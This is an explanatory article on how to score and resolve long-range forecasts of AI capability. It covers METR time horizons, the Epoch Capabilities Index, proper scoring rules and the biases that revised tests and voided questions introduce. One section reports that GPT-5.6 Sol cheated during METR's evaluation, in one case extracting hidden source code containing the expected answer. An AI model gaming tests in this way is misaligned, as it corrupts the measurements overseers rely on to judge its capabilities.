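# Scoring long-range forecasts of AI capability trends from irregular data

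## What these forecasts say and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of AI capability predicts how capable AI systems will be on a given date, or when they will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters usually fit a trend to measurements of past models and extend it, sometimes by months and often by years. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and expressing the comparison as a number. Meteorologists and epidemiologists refined many of the scoring tools, but they see outcomes within days or weeks, while a forecaster of AI capability may wait years. Every score below is a penalty unless marked otherwise, so lower is better.

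### Two measures of capability

Many of these forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes for selected systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most of its hundred or so tasks, largely in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter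 time at which it gives an 80% chance.

The horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, and the model typically finishes several times faster than a person would. Success doesn't drop off sharply at the horizon. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

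The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks. Any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so no single benchmark can carry a long trend. The method behind the index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, joins the benchmarks through one equation:

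score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. They anchored both on the WinoGrande benchmark, and Epoch rescales the numbers for the published index. On their scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. They found that capability on this scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85), so a fixed gain in index points corresponds roughly to a fixed number of doublings of the horizon.

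### Three forms of forecast

A forecaster can predict a value at a given date, such as the longest 50% horizon that METR will have published by 31 December 2027. Ho and colleagues did this by extending a trend of 0.55 capability units a year for three years and converting the result into a time horizon. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

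A forecaster can also fix the level and predict the date, such as when the published 50% horizon will first pass one work-month (taken here as 160 hours). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models stood at about one work-week (40 hours) in November 2026 and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching 160 hours takes two more doublings, which would happen by late June 2027 at that pace, or by January 2028 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. These inputs are secondhand, and the dates only illustrate this form of forecast. Still, two defensible readings of the trend give dates about seven months apart after only two doublings.

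Finally, a forecaster can give one probability for a yes/no event with a deadline, such as METR publishing a 50% horizon of at least 160 hours by 31 December 2027.

A forecaster answers the value, date and yes/no questions from the same beliefs. If the record can only rise, "the record reaches 160 hours by 31 December 2027" and "the record on 31 December 2027 is at least 160 hours" describe the same event, so they must get the same probability. Forecasters whose answers imply different probabilities for it have contradicted themselves, and this is worth checking before any outcome is known.

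### An irregular record

METR's series is irregular because it gains a point when a developer releases a model and METR has the capacity to test it. Its update log shows additions on 3 and 4 February 2026, and a 72-day gap between April and June 2025. A test typically takes at least one to two weeks, so even a prompt measurement lags the release.

Many models never get a time-horizon estimate. METR warns that its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models, and the same page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a horizon. Older models are also missing from the updated series. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

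The missing points are probably not a random sample. METR publishes a horizon once it has an estimate it is willing to defend, and such estimates have become harder to produce for the longest horizons. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Estimates of this kind have wide intervals, and METR marked any above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was then using. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added much longer tasks. These help with measuring long horizons, but adding them also changes the instrument partway through the series. The title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to describe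 those capabilities as harder to measure.

### Calibration and sharpness

With a record like this, a single number is a poor forecast because it doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. Its cumulative form, F(s), is the probability that the outcome will be s or less, where s is a number of hours for a forecast of the horizon and a date for a forecast of a crossing.

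Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows this by simulating the lifetimes of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random parts averaging three, two and one months. "Lucy" knows only the distribution of total lifetimes and issues it as her forecast for every product. "Hannah" learns the first two parts of each lifetime and is uncertain only about the last. Both are calibrated, but Hannah's forecasts are sharper. For one product, which failed after 4.53 months, the middle 50% of Lucy's distribution ran from 4.22 to 7.42 months and Hannah's from 4.08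 to 5.18. Because Lucy's forecast is the same for every product, it can't help anyone predict which will fail first.

The same thing happens with yes/no questions. Suppose half the questions in a set have a 70% chance of resolving yes and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who answers 40% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but a useful score has to penalize the failure to distinguish the likelier questions from the less likely ones.

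### Four scores

The Brier score handles yes/no events. With a stated probability p and an outcome o coded 1 for yes and 0 for no,

Brier = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. On the questions just described, a forecaster who always says 40% averages a penalty of 0.24, while one who correctly identifies which questions deserve 70% and which deserve 10% averages 0.15.

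The log score looks only at the probability given to what happened:

Log score = −ln p(outcome)

The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a forecast gives a yes/no event a 70% chance, the score is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the probability density at the outcome instead of p. Densities can exceed 1, so this version can be negative.

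The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. If y is the outcome,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ y})² ds

where 1{s ≥ y} equals 1 when s is at least y and 0 otherwise. Every threshold s poses a yes/no question, "will the outcome be s or less?", to which F(s) is the forecaster's answer. The squared gap is the Brier score on that question, and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. An equivalent form is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, with X and X′ drawn independently from the forecast. In words, it is the average distance from forecast to outcome, less half the forecast's own spread. If the forecast is a single number, what remains is the plain absolute error, in hours or months or whatever unit the question uses.

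Many forecasters publish only an interval. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends the interval score:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above u

The penalty always includes the interval's width. If the outcome falls outside the interval, the penalty also increases with the distance, at a rate that rises with the confidence claimed. Taggart and colleagues multiply the total by α/2, which doesn't change how intervals of the same level rank. Ho and colleagues give an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which they label a confidence interval. If we treat it as a 95% prediction interval, its width adds 27.4 to the penalty. With α at 0.05, each week outside the interval adds another 40, so the penalty would be 427.4 for an outcome of 40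 weeks and 91.4 for an outcome of one week. Forecasters who give several intervals can average suitably weighted scores. This average approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022).

### Why the rule must be proper

A simpler rule than any of these is to score each forecaster by the probability he gave to what happened. Unusually, a higher score is better here. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If he says 100%, he can expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. With belief q and report p, the expected score is (1 − q) + p(2q − 1), a straight line in p, so the best report is always one of the extremes, 0 or 1.

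A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes F, then under a proper rule S no other report G has a lower expected penalty:

E_F S(F, Y) ≤ E_F S(G, Y)

The rule is *strictly* proper if only F attains the minimum. The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the second term doesn't depend on p and the first is zero only when p = q. In the example above, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the mild conditions under which the log score and the CRPS are also strictly proper. The interval score is proper for the interval the forecaster is asked to give.

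An improper rule can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, and it can also rank honest forecasters in the wrong order. Taggart and colleagues added three more forecasters to their simulation and scored all five. The "linear" score in the table below is the negative of the forecast density at the outcome, which is the continuous version of the simple payment rule.

| Forecaster | Knowledge and error | CRPS | Log score | Linear score (improper) |
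|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Overall distribution only, no error | 1.374 | 2.275 | −0.122 |
| Muli | First part of the lifetime, no error | 0.949 | 1.858 | −0.186 |
| Hannah | First two parts, no error | 0.495 | 0.992 | −0.502 |
| Penny | As Hannah, but expects failure too early and too precisely | 0.576 | 1.290 | −0.670 |
| Omar | As Hannah, but expects failure too late and too vaguely | 1.001 | 1.429 | −0.251 |

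Hannah's forecasts are correct by construction, and she ranks first on both proper scores. Penny ranks first on the linear score because it rewards her overconfidence. She also beats Lucy comfortably on the proper scores, so a biased forecaster with good information can be more useful than a calibrated one with hardly any.

### Where the log score and the CRPS part ways

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who reports the true distribution gets the best expected score. Usually, though, two forecasters being compared are both wrong, and different proper rules can then rank them differently. In the table, Muli beats Omar on the CRPS but loses to him on the log score.

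The rules differ partly in how they treat outcomes that a forecaster considered almost impossible. In the log score example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% reduces the penalty by 0.009 if the event happens and raises it from 4.6 to 6.9 if it does not. At 100% the penalty for being wrong is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. A single infinite penalty would permanently ruin a forecaster's average, so organisers try to limit it. The FluSight influenza contest cut the log score off at 10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that the truncated score is no longer proper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome less likely than about 1 in 22,000 loses nothing by calling it impossible and can move that probability to other outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, instead limits the forecasts by accepting only probabilities between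 0.1% and 99.9% and adding a thin uniform layer to every density.

The CRPS stays finite even when a forecast gives the outcome no probability, and it depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome. Suppose one forecaster is certain the horizon will be 190 hours, another is certain it will be 20, and it turns out to be 200. Their CRPS penalties are 10 and 180, while the log score gives both the same infinite penalty. Credit for a near miss seems right for a noisy quantity like the time horizon, but the scoringutils paper warns that the CRPS can be lenient towards extreme errors.

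Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects even to the credit the CRPS gives for near misses. He shows that the CRPS favours outcomes close to the forecast's median, whether or not the forecaster put any probability there. For example, a forecaster who expects either a stall or a surge might put half the probability on 50 hours and half on 350. The penalty is 75 if the outcome is 350, which had half the probability, and also 75 if it is 200, which had none. With smooth humps instead of spikes, Du finds cases where the CRPS gives a better score to a forecaster who assigned the outcome far less density than a rival did. The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to forecasts with two humps. A plain trend extrapolation has one hump, and its median is where most of the probability is.

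Another of Du's examples matters more for long-range forecasts because it concerns the width of the forecast distribution. The outcome follows a standard normal distribution, and two forecasters centre their distributions correctly, but one makes the spread twice as wide as it should be and the other half as wide. The wide forecast does better on the log score, with an expected penalty of 1.74 against 2.23 for the narrow one, but the narrow forecast does better on the CRPS, with 0.61 against 0.66. Du cautions that the example does not prove that either rule generally favours wide or narrow forecasts. It does show that the choice of score can determine whether a cautious or a bold forecaster wins.

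Du concludes that an evaluation should always include the log score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, consider its heavy penalty for an occasional bad forecast a weakness, and note that it is awkward to apply when forecasters submit only quantiles. AI forecasting supplies only a handful of outcomes, so one very bad forecast can decide a log-score ranking. Reporting both scores takes little effort, and a disagreement between them is informative.

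### Plain or logarithmic scale

A forecaster can express the same belief in hours, work-weeks or doublings, and the choice doesn't affect how forecasters compare on the log score. Changing the unit multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For example, going from hours to forty-hour weeks lowers everyone's penalty by ln 40, or 3.69. Du proves that score differences stay the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale, including logarithms.

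The CRPS, however, can rank the same two forecasts differently depending on whether the horizon is measured in hours or in doublings. Suppose the horizon turns out to be 200 hours, and two forecasters predicted single values of 100 and 350 hours. The CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error, so the lower forecast scores better in hours (an error of 100 against 150), but the higher one scores better in doublings (0.81 against 1).

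Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring exponentially growing quantities on a log scale. The absolute error after taking logs equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed, which is close to what a trend forecaster is trying to get right. Among forecasters equally wrong about the rate, ranking by error in plain hours favours those who guessed low. If the horizon grows 64-fold, which is six doublings, a forecaster who expected five doublings misses by 32 times the starting value, and one who expected seven misses by 64 times. The interval from Ho and colleagues shows the same asymmetry. When it is scored in weeks, an outcome of 40 weeks is penalised far more than an outcome of one week, but on a natural-log scale the order reverses, with penalties of 14.0 for 40 weeks and 40.7 for one week.

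The choice between scoring in hours and scoring in logs matters more when scores are averaged. If the horizon is 10 hours in one year, 80 the next and 640 the year after, and a forecaster misses by half each time, the last year supplies 88% of the total penalty in hours, while in logs each year counts equally. Bosse and colleagues found the same effect when they rescored 92 weeks of forecasts from seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The models mostly kept their order on single forecasts, but their relative standing changed considerably when scores were averaged across dates and countries.

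The choice of scale also matters for predicted dates. If the crossing comes 12 months after the forecast, a guess of 6 months beats a guess of 20 when errors are measured in calendar months (6 against 8), but loses on a logarithmic scale of waiting time. Calendar months are still a more natural unit for dates than plain hours are for horizons. Under steady growth each doubling takes a fixed number of months, so errors in calendar months, doublings and ECI points are roughly proportional to one another, while errors in plain hours are not proportional to any of them. This is a good reason to score horizons in logs when a comparison also includes dates or index values.

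The scorer has to choose a scale without reference to the forecasts or the outcome, and apply it to both before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of finished CRPS values instead gives an improper score. When Bosse and colleagues tried the equivalent with interval scores on simulated data, the overconfident models scored best.

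## Fixing the question before the data arrive

Forecasters can only be compared if they agree on what will count as the outcome before anyone knows it. This is hard for forecasts of AI capability because testers revise their numbers, replace their tests and skip some models. The usual safeguard is a resolution rule, which states in advance which source and which reading will be used to settle the question.

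### The quantity

A question about "METR's time horizon" has at least two answers, because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon. In the curve that METR fits, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, while the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

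The kind of work a forecast covers also matters. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A forecast of METR's number can therefore be right even when a forecast about work inside companies is wrong.

The question writer also has to say which models count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. The estimate in Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, and METR's in November 2026 was 1.9 times. METR explained that it had included models Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the higher figure. A public question is safer if it counts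 only released models.

Finally, different analysts get different horizons from the same data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and its estimates did better under proper scoring rules on held-out data. Fithian's estimates may well be better than METR's, but a resolution rule still has to specify whose estimates to use.

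### Versions and vintages

METR's January 2026 move from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. METR listed seven models with a 50% horizon on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
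| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but the answer to a threshold question can still change. If someone had asked whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours, the answer would have changed from no to yes even though GPT-5 had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the quantity being measured also changed a little. METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks alone, the new software moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, although METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the software.

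Naming the version in the question isn't enough, because results can change under the same version label. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves for version 1.1. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models pass most of the suite, so their curves reached 50% at tasks that were too long. METR reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which could have changed a reading of 15 hours to 12.

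The question writer can specify a vintage, meaning the data as they stood on a given date, because even a small revision can change how a question resolves when the value is near the threshold. METR first gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, but its January 2026 table lists 173 minutes under the same version 1.0. The FAQ on METR's tracker page still gave GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes months after METR had raised it to 214.

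Values in the Epoch Capabilities Index can change after publication because Ho and colleagues estimate all models and benchmarks together, so new scores for one model can shift the estimates for others. They also suspect that the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results could therefore change a frontier model's estimate. OpenAI's o1 has an index value of 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. That difference hardly matters for describing a trend, but it could change the answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of 142.5.

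The question writer can use the first published value or the latest one. The first is available sooner and doesn't change, but using it would have kept METR's fitting mistake. The latest includes corrections but can always change again. A reasonable compromise is to read the value a month after the deadline, save a copy and ignore later changes.

### One model with three readings

In its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Three ways of treating such runs give very different horizons:

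| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A question asking whether METR would measure a horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of June would resolve to no under the first treatment and yes under the other two. A rule that names METR's standard method settles which treatment to use, but not what to do about METR's statement that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement.

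It seems better to count the standard reading, noise included, even when its publisher distrusts it, and to say so in advance so that forecasters can allow for the noise. Distrusted readings come mostly from the strongest models, so excluding them would remove many of the highest readings and bias threshold questions towards no.

### Dates and missing measurements

A model has a release date, a test date and a publication date, and a deadline can fall between them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was released in 2025, but its horizon did not appear in METR's log until 3 February 2026. A question about the best horizon at the end of 2025 would include the model if release dates count and exclude it if publication dates count. A model can also have two publication dates. The log lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 and again on 3 February 2026, after METR moved to version 1.1.

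A question can date each result by when METR publishes it or by when the model was released. Publication dates are easier to verify, but they make the forecast depend partly on METR's workload. Release dates are closer to what most people want to know, but the question then has to stay open until METR tests the relevant models, which it may never do. Untested models don't affect a question about what METR will publish, but a question about what models can do needs a second source or a clause that voids it if relevant models go untested.

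### Tests that change or disappear

The 2025 AI Digest survey asked forecasters about AI benchmarks and other indicators for the end of that year, and Epoch AI describes how the questions resolved. One question was whether OpenAI's own rating of the persuasion risk its models pose would rise from medium to high. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, so the organisers marked the question not applicable.

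The FrontierMath question, about a set of very hard mathematics problems, took its starting value from one source and its outcome from another. Forecasters saw a starting score of about 25%, from OpenAI's internal test of o3. Epoch's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, and the final score of 40.7% also came from Epoch's testing. The score rose by a factor of 1.6 from OpenAI's figure and 2.2 from Epoch's. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so question writers also have to specify which problem set counts if a question spans that date.

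OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, keeps changing. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. The organisers also changed the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch published its analysis. The outcome for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from Gemini 3 Pro's scores on only five of them, and Epoch thinks that untested models might have done better.

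Developers can also stop using a benchmark that is still available. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, no longer usefully measured coding ability. If other developers also stop reporting results, the record score may stall while models keep improving. A question about the highest reported score would still resolve, but the answer would be weak evidence of capability.

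### Costa's audit of the public record

A backup source would help in many of these cases, but often there isn't one. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for a selection of 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa had set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the record couldn't support the analysis without strong assumptions.

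Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all the sample's closed releases from 2026. A question about the horizon of the first model trained with a given amount of compute would therefore be hard to resolve. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon in Costa's record. That finding should be read narrowly, because METR's log lists 2025 measurements of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

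Costa also found that 52 of 71 substantive quantitative events (73.2%) came from METR's programme. The record has 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, or 52 values, so he appears to have counted each system twice. Counting each system once would lower the share to about 58%. Either way, if METR stopped publishing, many questions would lose their only source.

### Scoring an old forecast on a new version

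When a tester replaces its instrument, scorers may have to judge an old forecast by a new reading. Costa modelled the link between METR's two versions as a straight line on a log scale:

log₂(new) = a + b × log₂(old)

If the slope b is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, and multiplying the old forecast by that factor corrects it. If b isn't 1, the growth rate changes too. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206 from seven systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, one doubling on version 1.0 would be 1.206 doublings on version 1.1, a factor of 2.3.

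Suppose a forecaster correctly predicted that the horizon on version 1.0 would grow from one hour to 16 hours, or four doublings. If the versions agree at one hour, version 1.1 will show a horizon of about 28 hours, or 4.8 doublings, and without a conversion the forecast will seem to have missed by 0.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months on version 1.0, it reaches 16 hours after 28 months on that version but after only about 23 on version 1.1, so a correct date forecast will also look five months too late. Across Costa's interval, 16 hours on version 1.0 converts to anything from 17 to 47 hours on version 1.1, so the conversion itself adds considerable uncertainty.

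The evidence that the slope differs from 1 is also weaker than the interval suggests. Costa notes that his regression treats the old horizons as error-free, and he calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of 1.26. Costa's figure may be lower because he froze his data in August, after METR had corrected its curves. Without the two GPT-4 models, the slope from the table drops to 1.03, and the new version simply multiplies the horizons by about 1.23. Costa got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275 when he dropped one system at a time, but that check doesn't cover dropping both GPT-4 models.

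Fithian offers a possible reason for the odd behaviour of the GPT-4 models. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Both models have horizons in that range, so a small change in measured performance can change their horizons a lot. A constant factor may be good enough for forecasts about the frontier, though five models are too few to be sure.

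### Freezing, linking or voiding

Freezing the question to the old version preserves its meaning, but works only while someone keeps using that version. METR's version 1.0 series ends with models from November 2025, so a question tied to it and closing in 2027 would get no new reading. Version 1.1 contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. A 160-hour reading on that suite would require extrapolating the fitted curve far beyond the tasks. Freezing suits questions that close soon and have thresholds well inside the suite's range.

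A question can still be resolved after its test changes if the tester has measured enough models on both versions to link their scores. The question writer should fix the linking formula beforehand, because the choice of scale can change how the question resolves. When Costa linked MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) and 1.31 on percentages. For METR's horizons, a constant factor based on the strongest models measured on both versions is simple and requires little data.

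The writer can also void the question, so that nobody receives a score. This looks neutral, but it can distort a track record if the chance of a void depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has probability q, and the question becomes void with probability v₁ if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't. Among the questions that still resolve, the share of yes outcomes is

q(1 − v₁) / [q(1 − v₁) + (1 − q)(1 − v₀)]

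This equals q only if v₁ and v₀ are the same (leaving aside events that are certain or impossible). With AI capability they may well differ, because the strongest models are the ones that exceed what the tests can measure. Suppose 100 questions each have a 70% chance of a yes, and the true answer is yes for 70 of them, but half of those 70 are voided because the model was too strong to measure. Only 35 of the remaining 65 questions, or 54%, resolve yes. A forecaster who correctly said 70% on all 100 now looks overconfident and averages a Brier score of 0.275, while one who said 50% gets 0.25. Without the voids, the first forecaster would have scored 0.21 and the second 0.25, so voiding reverses the ranking in favour of the forecaster who expected slower progress.

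The bias can also run the other way. If a question resolves yes as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but becomes void if the tester quits first, voiding removes only questions that hadn't yet resolved yes. Some of those would have resolved no and are now missing from the track record.

If a void clause is written in advance, forecasters at least know to predict the probability of a yes given that the question resolves. That probability is 54% in the example, and readers shouldn't mistake it for the probability of the event. Voiding a question later is worse because the organiser may already know who benefits. If the organiser has to do so, they can still publish the forecasts and show the score under each possible outcome. The median forecast on the persuasion question was 40%, so its Brier score would have been 0.16 for a no and 0.36 for a yes.

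### A complete question

The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update make a long-range question more practical. The question below is about what METR publishes, so it always resolves. Forecasters have to account for the chance that METR stops testing, and they should state that chance separately so readers can see how much it affects the forecast.

Question: Will METR publish, by 31 December 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any released AI model?

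Resolution rule:

1. The reading is METR's own point estimate of the 50% horizon, in hours of human working time, on its main suite for measuring time horizons. Horizons at other success rates, estimates by other analysts and conversions from other indexes do not count.
2. The reading must appear on METR's website by 31 December 2027. The dates on which the developer released the model and METR tested it do not matter, but customers outside the developer must have access to the model by the deadline. A release to selected customers is enough.
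3. The reference version is the suite that METR used in its update of 20 November 2026. If METR moves to another suite, a reading on the reference version still decides the question wherever METR publishes one for the model.
4. If METR publishes a reading only on the newer suite, the question writer takes the five models with the longest reference-version horizons among those that METR has measured on both suites. The writer divides the new reading by the geometric mean of their new-to-old ratios. With fewer than five such models, the new reading counts unchanged.
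5. If METR gives several readings for one model, the reading under its standard treatment of cheating counts. A reading counts even if METR calls it unreliable. If METR gives only a lower bound, the bound counts as the reading.
6. The question writer reads all values on 31 January 2028 and saves a copy. Corrections that METR has made by then count, and later ones do not.
7. If no reading meets these conditions, the question resolves no. This applies even if METR has left the strongest models untested or has stopped publishing time horizons.

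## Setting the width of a forecast and testing it on past data

To answer a question like this one, most forecasters would start by extending the trend. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the date on which it reaches a target is

arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025 and which had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. A horizon of 16 hours is three times as long, or 1.58 doublings away. A horizon of 167 hours, which is a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year and slightly more than the 160 hours in the question above, is 4.97 doublings away. The doubling time depends on how far back the trend goes, and METR gives three values:

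| Models included | Doubling time | 16 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2026 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | October 2026 | July 2028 |

So far the middle rate has done best. For 20 November 2026, the date of METR's latest update, the three rates imply horizons of 89, 36 and 19 hours, and Faisal reported about 40 hours for that month. METR's first reading of at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, came in May 2026, between the dates when the two faster rates reach 16 hours. These are loose checks, because the May reading was only a lower bound and the November figure is secondhand and came after a change of tasks. In January 2026, nothing in the data singled out the middle rate.

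### Where the uncertainty comes from

The starting value is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. At the middle rate, those doublings take 275 days, so uncertainty about one existing model's capability is enough to spread the arrival date over nine months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for a later record, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range is 3.7 doublings, or 16 months at the middle rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put little limit on how high the estimate could go. In a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limitations, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

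An error in the starting value moves every arrival date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. METR's 95% interval for the middle rate's doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which spreads the arrival date over 86 days for a 16-hour target and 268 days for a 167-hour target. The two errors are also related, because if the latest reading is too high, the forecast starts too high and probably uses too fast a rate.

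METR's intervals don't account for uncertainty about which window of data to fit. A short window responds sooner to a change of pace but includes fewer models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported METR's first estimate of the pace since 2024. A forecaster who can't choose a window can give each rate a probability and mix the resulting distributions. The two faster rates reach 160 hours by the end of 2027 but the slowest doesn't, so a forecaster who gives the slowest rate a 25% chance would put the probability of reaching 160 hours by then at 75%, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

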